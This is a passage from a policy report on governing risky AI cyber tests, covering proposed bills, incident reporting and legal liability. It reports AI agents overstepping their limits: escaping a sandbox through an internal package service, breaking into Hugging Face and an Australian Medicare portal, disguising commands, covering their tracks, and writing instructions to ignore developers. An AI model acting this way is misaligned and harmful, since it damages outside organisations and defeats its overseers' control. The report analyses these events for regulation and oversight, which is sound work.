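The Brennan Center's proposal is wider, because Toh wants safeguards for "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors", whether or not they are tests. The July attack supports his argument, because Hugging Face had no warning of OpenAI's test and no chance to refuse the risk. But internal use also includes employees writing software with a model, which often requires access to live systems, so full isolation suits that work less well than a hacking test.

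### What a rule could require

OpenAI has adopted versions of several of these controls voluntarily. A law could make them compulsory and let an inspector check them.

| Requirement | What an inspector would examine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from live networks | Network settings, and a trial in which staff try to reach an outside address from the test machine | Local copies of the software the model needs; less realistic tests |
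| Logging and live monitoring | Where the tester stores the records, and how quickly staff answered past alerts | Computing power: by OpenAI's estimate, about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use |
| A named person who can stop a run | The duty roster, the person's written authority and a timed drill | Staff on call day and night; work lost to false alarms |
| Checks on vendors | The contract, and a signed network check for each set-up | Staff time before the first run |
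| Prior authorisation above a capability threshold | The containment plan, results from earlier models and the planned number of agents | Delay; expert staff at the authority |

A ban on direct internet connections would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through the internal package service, so an inspector would have to trace indirect routes too. A tester can close the package route by copying the packages into the sandbox beforehand, though a run may then fail because a package is missing. If a test needs the internet, as AISI thought its own did, the rule could allow connections to a short list of addresses.

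A much easier precaution is to give fictional targets names with endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve and no real website can use. With such names, Irregular's invented targets could not have matched the addresses of real organisations.

The tester should keep the log on a system that the model cannot write to, because some of the July agents disguised their commands. An inspector could check the monitoring by staging a harmless violation and timing the response, since they could not tell from the company's policy whether anyone had switched the monitors on.

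The person with authority to stop a run also needs to know when to do so. If a rule had required an automatic halt after any unauthorised network activity, OpenAI's on-call staff could not have let the test continue on 27 June without justifying a restart. Whoever can stop a run should not report to the team waiting for the results.

A contract promising isolation would not have been enough at Irregular, because neither company knew the machines were online. The rule has to name one party to check the connection and sign for it. If the rule only made both companies responsible, each might again rely on the other to check.

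Requiring authorisation above a capability threshold is partly circular, because the test is meant to measure the capability that determines whether authorisation is needed. An authority could instead use the score of the developer's previous model, or a forecast such as OpenAI's August warning about Astra. It could not approve every run, since Anthropic's review alone covered 141,006 runs. A workable permit would cover one environment, one family of models and a maximum number of agents, and would lapse if the tester changed any of these. Academic researchers who work with models below the threshold would not need a permit. For tests of models above it, a slow authority could delay results that defenders need.

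### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills in the US House could strengthen federal control over internal testing, though neither contains a specific rule on isolating a test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July and cited the attack on Hugging Face. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack did not prompt the original draft.

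Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a slowdown or shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If it disobeyed, it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. DHS could verify compliance by inspecting the site.

Covered incidents include a model hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism and a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Both descriptions fit the July attack well, but the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the attack may not qualify because it happened during an internal evaluation.

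The bill, however, defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents were on Hugging Face's servers. The ExploitGym runs arguably stopped being red-teaming at that point. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could apply that phrase to the whole of each run, including the part on Hugging Face's servers.

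Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another possible gap in the bill, which it says covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI never offered the research model that did most of the damage to anyone. The bill's text is less clear on this point. It covers a company that operates a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, offers that system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify because of the products it sells.

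The bill requires the company to be able to stop "a covered technology", a term that depends only on computing cost. A sufficiently expensive research model might therefore be covered too. DHS would have to update its definitions of covered companies and technologies every year, so it could settle whether such models are covered. It would have no similar power to remove the exclusion for testing.

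That exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving a monitor or resisting a shutdown, and without the exclusion a company might have to report every time they succeed. Congress could serve the same purpose by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

Even without the exclusion, the ability to stop a model would not have ended the July attack sooner. OpenAI could already stop its tests, but it did not realise in time that it needed to.

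The prospect of a shutdown may also discourage reporting. Timothy Laseter, a business professor quoted in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, fears that companies would hide weaknesses if a report automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. The bill makes neither automatic, and DHS would have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. But a company's own report could still be the basis for an order against it.

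### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives the same day, explicitly covers internal use. In a statement released by Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin called OpenAI's escape the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow it. Unlike SB 53, it would have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for these frameworks. That official might be able to require isolated testing. The bill's own list covers decisions about internal use and protection of the model's weights but does not mention keeping a model's attacks inside a sandbox.

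The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would face a stricter review. Each would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate, with reports at least every six months. This organisation could object to a plan that ignored cyber tests, which an ordinary compliance audit might approve.

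Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts loss of control as such an incident even if nobody is hurt. The July attack would probably have been reportable for that reason, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

The commerce secretary could also suspend internal use of a model, but only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is as high as California's. An official who had learned on 27 June that OpenAI's agents were misusing the company's network would have struggled to prove a danger that large.

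This emergency power could conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while the AI Kill Switch Act would give DHS a separate power to shut models down.

### The dispute over state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It appears to cover existing laws as well as new ones, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

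The clause also covers state requirements that a developer obtain outside approval for a model's "evaluation", where the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. A state therefore probably could not require a permit for a dangerous cyber test because of catastrophic risk. A simple duty to isolate tests might survive, but the state would have trouble enforcing it without outside inspections or incident reports. The bill exempts general laws that do not target AI developers, so a state rule in EFF's technology-neutral form would have a better chance of surviving.

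Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the clause as a way to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made a similar argument at a panel on 1 December, warning that inconsistent rules weigh most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The small-business burden is a weak argument against frontier safety laws, which mainly bind the developers of the largest models.

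CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a few safety laws.

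Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that states need to be able to respond to new risks. He objected to the three-year limit on state laws in the Great American AI Act, the draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The bill since introduced, the FRONTIER Act, is worse for the states on this point because its preemption clause has no end date. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the June provision. Fiefia accepts federal responsibility for catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which narrows his disagreement with the sponsors.

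The legal scholar Charlie Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner).

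On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary that would turn the clause into "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the change. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chairman the day before, also wants a federal floor and is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

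Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the federal bill's 72 hours, but a state could combine a long deadline with strict isolation rules. If courts compared whole laws, the state might lose the isolation rules along with the deadline. Comparing one provision at a time would avoid that, but companies would still face a mix of state and federal rules.

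### The comparison with biological laboratories

Biologists already work with things that can spread if they escape. American laboratories use four biosafety levels, from basic precautions at level 1 to sealed facilities for agents such as the Ebola virus at level 4. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, a research funder, have long required an institution's biosafety committee to approve some genetic experiments before they begin. At least two committee members must come from outside the institution.

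This approach suits cyber tests because a regulator could match containment to the expected danger, and a committee could question a plan before the team has invested in the run. The biological guidelines also add requirements for cultures larger than 10 litres. A rule on cyber testing could similarly require stronger safeguards for a test with 10,000 agents than for one with ten.

The comparison with virus laboratories is weaker for the barrier itself. A virus does not look for a way out of the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw in the system around them. A sandbox that passes an inspection can therefore still fail against a more capable model. Someone who steals a model can also copy it perfectly and run it on many machines, without the skill and equipment needed to grow a dangerous virus.

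Copying also has safety advantages. Unlike a laboratory, which can't duplicate its building, a developer can duplicate a test environment and have experts attack the copy before the real run.

Biologists usually know something about a pathogen before they choose a containment level. For a modified organism, they can start from the danger of the original and adjust. A developer could similarly start from the previous model and add a margin, but the margin might be too small if the new model is much more capable.

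Formal levels do not prevent staff from being wrong about what they are handling. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention moved anthrax samples to less secure laboratories because they wrongly believed they had killed the bacteria. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, although none fell ill. Irregular's accidents also followed from a false belief about a precaution. A direct check before work began could have caught either mistake.

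### The comparison with experimental aircraft

In aviation, permission to test is separate from approval to sell. The US Federal Aviation Administration can issue an experimental certificate for a research aircraft that has not met the standards for ordinary use. The applicant states the purpose of the experiment, the estimated flying time or number of flights, and the area where the aircraft will fly. Flight tests must take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic.

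A similar permit for cyber tests would cover OpenAI's research model even though the company never meant to release it. The permit would also require the developer to describe the test in advance, including the number of agents and the systems they could reach.

But the internet has no equivalent of an empty stretch of ocean. A crashing aircraft can damage only what lies within its flying range, while a model with a live connection can reach a company on another continent in seconds. Testers have to build their own empty space, so a cyber permit would depend much more on the sandbox than an aviation permit depends on the choice of airspace. Test pilots also have a strong reason to stop that an AI company's staff lack, because the pilots share the danger of their flights.

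Flight testers handle unknown dangers by starting at cautious speeds and altitudes and raising the limits step by step. AI testers could likewise begin with a few agents, short runs and limited tools. This works less well if danger appears suddenly as tests get larger. The July agents achieved more as a group than they could have alone, so a safe run with ten agents is weak evidence that a run with a thousand would be safe. A permit could cap the number of agents and require the tester to get new approval, based on the records of the smaller run, before raising the cap.

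## Reporting, notifying and investigating incidents

Even a test that follows strict rules can go wrong, and the tester may be the only party that knows. The victim needs to be told quickly so that it can fix the flaw and look for damage. An authority needs to be told so that it can check whether other testers have the same fault and decide whether to intervene. The public has an interest in knowing how often tests go wrong and who runs them badly, but an announcement before the victim has fixed the flaw could attract other attackers. A developer can carry out one of these duties and neglect the others, as OpenAI did after one of its agents broke into an Australian government website.

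### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the usual public safeguards, and had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a portal for statistics published by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

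Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in during a review of old runs | 54 |
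| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
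| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The flaw stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew about it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI's delay accounts for 29 of those days and the agency's handling for five. The choice of a public inbox added only about 36 hours, though it looks careless. Kwon said staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to reach technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

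Services Australia, the victim of the break-in, is part of the government, but telling it did not amount to telling an authority. The agency rated the impact as low and concentrated on the repair. The AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in only after the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute.

The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. A victim has good reason to want to delay publication until it has fixed the flaw, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment, so a rule should not let it delay indefinitely.

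Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). By then OpenAI was monitoring such tests as they ran. Kwon said the monitoring had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

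A rule must first define what a developer has to report. A definition based on serious harm will miss cases like Medicare. Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which bases reporting more on what a model does or could do. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists triggers such as attempts to evade human oversight, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department would decide which models the act covers.

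The Medicare break-in does not clearly fit any of these. The agent got around a website's access controls, which is different from evading its own overseers, and a statistics portal is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act has four triggers, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A simpler trigger would be any unauthorised access by a model to a system outside the test, which staff could usually establish from the records without estimating the damage.

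Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a hub that would collect reports of situations likely to cause harm as well as confirmed harm. On 27 June, OpenAI staff noticed that the company's agents had scanned its internal network, which harmed nobody outside the company. If companies had to report near misses within seven days, an authority would have known about the scan by 4 July, a week before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

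A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small authority with trivial cases. Developers could instead send individual reports when a model crosses a security boundary and periodic summaries of the rest.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses voluntarily to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Anonymity would be harder to achieve for frontier AI. Few companies run tests with thousands of agents, so the details alone could reveal which company had filed a report.

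Deadlines usually run from the moment a developer learns of an incident. Moran's bill would allow seven days and the FRONTIER Act 72 hours. Counting from 12 August, a report on the Medicare break-in would have been due on 19 August under Moran's bill or 15 August under the FRONTIER Act. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in. To shorten that delay, a rule would also have to require developers to monitor their tests and keep records.

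A short deadline produces incomplete reports, so Moran's bill would let a developer file an initial report and add to it later. As Moran describes the bill, the reports go to the Commerce Department. A developer could meet that deadline and still delay telling the victim, unless the law set a separate deadline for doing so.

Confidentiality matters because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Moran's bill would keep reports from the public, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The commerce secretary would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. But outsiders could not judge whether tests were becoming safer without some published figures.

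The secretary could also use a report to enforce the law. A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate violation. If the Medicare break-in had been reportable and OpenAI had reported it to the Commerce Department on 10 September, the report would have been 22 days late and the maximum fine would have been about $44 million.

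### Whether penalties discourage reporting

Timothy Laseter, a business professor, fears that punitive rules would lead companies to hide weaknesses. He thinks policy should mainly aim to get companies to disclose problems quickly and fix them together. According to Buie-Moltz, he argues that AI systems change too fast for familiar methods of oversight, and that tests can expose dangers neither developers nor regulators expected. When that happens, the government depends on what developers choose to tell it.

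Developers have often disclosed incidents late when disclosure was voluntary. OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI officials also knew that agents had taken over a German wiki but decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said it had not considered the takeover a security incident. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

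Some of these delays occurred because incidents went unnoticed, which a penalty for late reporting would not prevent. Voluntary searches also found break-ins that the victims had missed, including the one at Medicare and at least two of Anthropic's. The law should address Laseter's worry, because a developer that expects punishment for whatever it finds may search less thoroughly.

Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, suggests product recalls as a model. Manufacturers often find defects that customers and regulators cannot see, so the system needs incentives to disclose and consequences for companies that fail to act. For AI tests, a law could bar the use of a prompt and honest report as evidence against whoever filed it, and set penalties for late or false reports. The authority could still act on evidence from other sources, so reporting a reckless test would not excuse it.

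Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions, and that it would support mandatory disclosure because this would set "clear expectations". By his account, fear of punishment does not seem to have been the company's main problem.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its standard on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment to the company's safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation.

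OpenAI's framework puts complex cases, generally those involving third parties, on a slower track with no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI would have put the attack on Hugging Face on this track (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)). The cases that most affect outsiders therefore have no publication deadline. There are sound reasons to withhold details while a victim repairs its systems, but they do not justify withholding a short notice that an incident has occurred. The framework allows such a notice but does not require it.

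An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. This may help the employee, but the company still decides what the public learns.

OpenAI released the framework with reports on six incidents. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore developers' messages. The six did not include the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had reported to Services Australia six days earlier. An official in the Australian minister's office read about the new deadlines in the press and asked whether OpenAI was about to publish that case too. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. It is also working on a way to report incidents to the US government.

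### The METR and Redwood inquiry

When a developer discloses an incident itself, outsiders have to rely on its account. OpenAI therefore let outside researchers study how its agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. This inquiry was separate from the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used free credits, worth about $400,000, for running AI models.

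OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. According to METR and Redwood's summary, it excluded the safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. The researchers could therefore explain why agents joined the attack, but not why OpenAI's staff had allowed the test to continue on 27 June.

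OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The researchers changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after comments from OpenAI.

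Critics object that AI companies largely control the investigation of their own breaches, despite a conflict of interest (SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*). METR, which relies on good relations with developers, concedes part of this problem. It worried that a harsh report might stop developers from inviting outsiders in future, and it acknowledges that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different.

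The inquiry was still much better than none. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, the second time to provide fuller records after they pointed out gaps. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which no outsider at the time could easily have obtained without its consent.

### Routine investigations and a public board

METR has proposed that developers log every incident and investigate the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from sandboxes and trying to cover their tracks.

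An investigation would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. It would then look for the cause, for instance by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's remedy would work. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They might also have the developer retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts sooner.

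METR's work at OpenAI covered much of the first part but excluded incidents during training, so the public still relies mainly on OpenAI for the finding that training had rewarded cheating.

A developer can decline such an inquiry, which is one reason members of Congress want a public board. On 18 November, Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would examine major incidents and recommend ways to prevent others, but would have no power to regulate or enforce (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*).

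Air accident investigation works in a similar way. The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for the causes of crashes and issues recommendations, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions. US law bars the use of the board's accident reports in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to treat the inquiry as the start of a lawsuit.

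The proposed board may offer weaker protection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the bill, the board's reviews would not assign liability, but that alone would not stop a victim from using a review in court. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports a broader protection, under which nobody would face liability based on the findings. A company's lawyers would want the wording settled before they let engineers speak freely.

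The new board would also be less independent than the transportation board, which is separate from the aviation regulator. The new board would sit inside an agency of the Department of Homeland Security. President Trump abolished an earlier Cyber Safety Review Board in the same department in January 2025. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish.

The transportation board must by law investigate civil aircraft accidents, whereas the new board would need a majority vote to open each investigation. The new board's remit covers significant incidents affecting US organisations. The Hugging Face incident might qualify, but the Medicare break-in probably would not, because the victim was Australian.

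Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a stronger board in September. It would be independent, could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them. Congress can also hold its own inquiries. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over the hacks.

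Unlike crash investigators, investigators of AI incidents could run the same model again in a copy of the test environment and watch what it does, but only if the developer had kept the model, the records and the settings. Public investigators can usually reach the wreckage of a crash, whereas a developer holds nearly all the evidence of a failed test on its own machines. A board would therefore need the power, as soon as it learned of an incident, to order the developer to preserve that evidence.

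## Who is liable for harm done during a test

An investigation can establish how a test went wrong without deciding who should be punished under criminal law or who should pay compensation in a civil claim. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, no prosecutor had brought charges over the break-ins of 2026. This is in large part because hacking laws depend on what a person intended or knew.

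### An intrusion that no person ordered

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). For its basic offence, a prosecutor must prove that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. In the July case, a prosecutor could easily prove that the access was unauthorised and that information was obtained, because Hugging Face had not let anyone into its production servers and the agents took private code and credentials. It would be harder to find a person who intended the access.

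A model is not a person in law, so only the developer or its staff could commit the offence. A company normally commits a crime through employees acting for it, so a prosecutor would have to find someone at OpenAI who meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The staff meant the agents to attack practice targets, which OpenAI was entitled to attack. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) says that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

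Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the July attack would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. His comparison holds for the acts, but it may not hold for intent. A court can attribute an employee's intention to the employer, but no court has yet done this with an AI agent.

A recent ruling bears on who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent acts for someone. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for customers. On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court applied this finding to California's equivalent law too.

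The ruling protects a developer whose customer sends an agent to a site. In a test, the developer is usually also the user, so OpenAI could not argue that a customer had sent the agent. Perplexity's customers had chosen to visit Amazon, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face. The court also limited its holding to the facts of the case, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In the Irregular cases, a court would first have to decide whether the developer or the evaluator was the user.

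The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result. Under section 1, it is an offence to make a computer perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so the section covers a criminal who releases a program to break in wherever it can. AISI's staff intended its agents to attack the institute's own ranges. Leaving the internet connection open may have been careless, but that is not an offence under section 1. Recklessly impairing a computer is an offence under section 3, but only if the person knew that the act was unauthorised.

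### Recklessness and later awareness

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a CFAA clause on recklessness might offer a way around the problem of intent. It argues that a company may be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and runs the model in an environment connected to outside networks. But the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, so the prosecutor still has to prove that the unauthorised access was intentional.

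Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the full text of the firm's alert, relies on two earlier cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-copying program spread across the early internet without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car's system. However, Morris and Porsche had both deliberately sent code to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from them.

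Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur". Criminal lawyers often define recklessness more loosely, as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. OpenAI's decision to resume cyber tests on 7 July, days after agents had taken over its package service, comes closer to meeting this looser definition.

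Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that after several such accidents developers can no longer claim not to know what their models can do. But the CFAA requires an intention to gain access, and the accidents show only that developers knew of a risk. The argument would be much stronger against staff who learned during a run that agents were inside a stranger's system and let the run continue. OpenAI's staff knew less than that on 27 June, because the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network.

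US courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when someone believes a fact is highly probable and takes steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that switched off its monitors to avoid learning of break-ins would therefore be at greater legal risk than one that merely failed to switch them on.

The executive order of 2 June told the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an order cannot change the elements of a crime. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau will focus on people who build models in order to commit crimes. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could still decide to make an example of a company that tested recklessly and caused substantial damage.

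Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", Mills reports. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, doubts that changing the law would help, because computer crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could follow that principle by making it an offence to release any program with reckless disregard for the chance that it will break into other people's computers. The offence would cover self-spreading viruses as well as AI agents.

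### Negligence

In a civil case, the victim only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. The CFAA allows civil claims, typically by victims who lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of responding to a break-in counts as a loss. But the victim must prove a violation of the Act, so it still faces the problem of proving intent.

Negligence law avoids that problem because it concerns carelessness. The victim must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates. If a developer tells a model to attack and switches off its safeguards, a court could readily find that the developer has a duty to take care to contain the model. This duty has one important limit, which concerns financial loss.

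OpenAI's best defence in July would have been that the harm was unforeseeable, because no AI model was known to have escaped a test and attacked a company before. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that a developer should not escape responsibility merely because the path to the harm was new or obscure. On that approach, OpenAI could be liable even if it could not have foreseen the exact flaw its agents would use. It had warned in its 2025 framework that a model might get past a sandbox. Calo expects later defendants to have a harder time, since they can no longer say that such an attack has never happened.

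California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove carelessness, and the defendant may argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

US courts sometimes decide whether a defendant was careless by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. Under the formula, a defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution whose cost, *B*, is lower than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. When a precaution only reduces the probability, *P* is the size of the reduction. Each row in this example describes one series of tests, and all the numbers are invented.

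| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a break-in | Loss from a break-in | Expected loss avoided | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network check before the first run | $5,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $1 million | $15,000 | Yes |
| Live monitoring | $200,000 | Falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | $1 million | $4,000 | No |
| Live monitoring, for a model whose attack could spread | $200,000 | Falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | $100 million | $400,000 | Yes |

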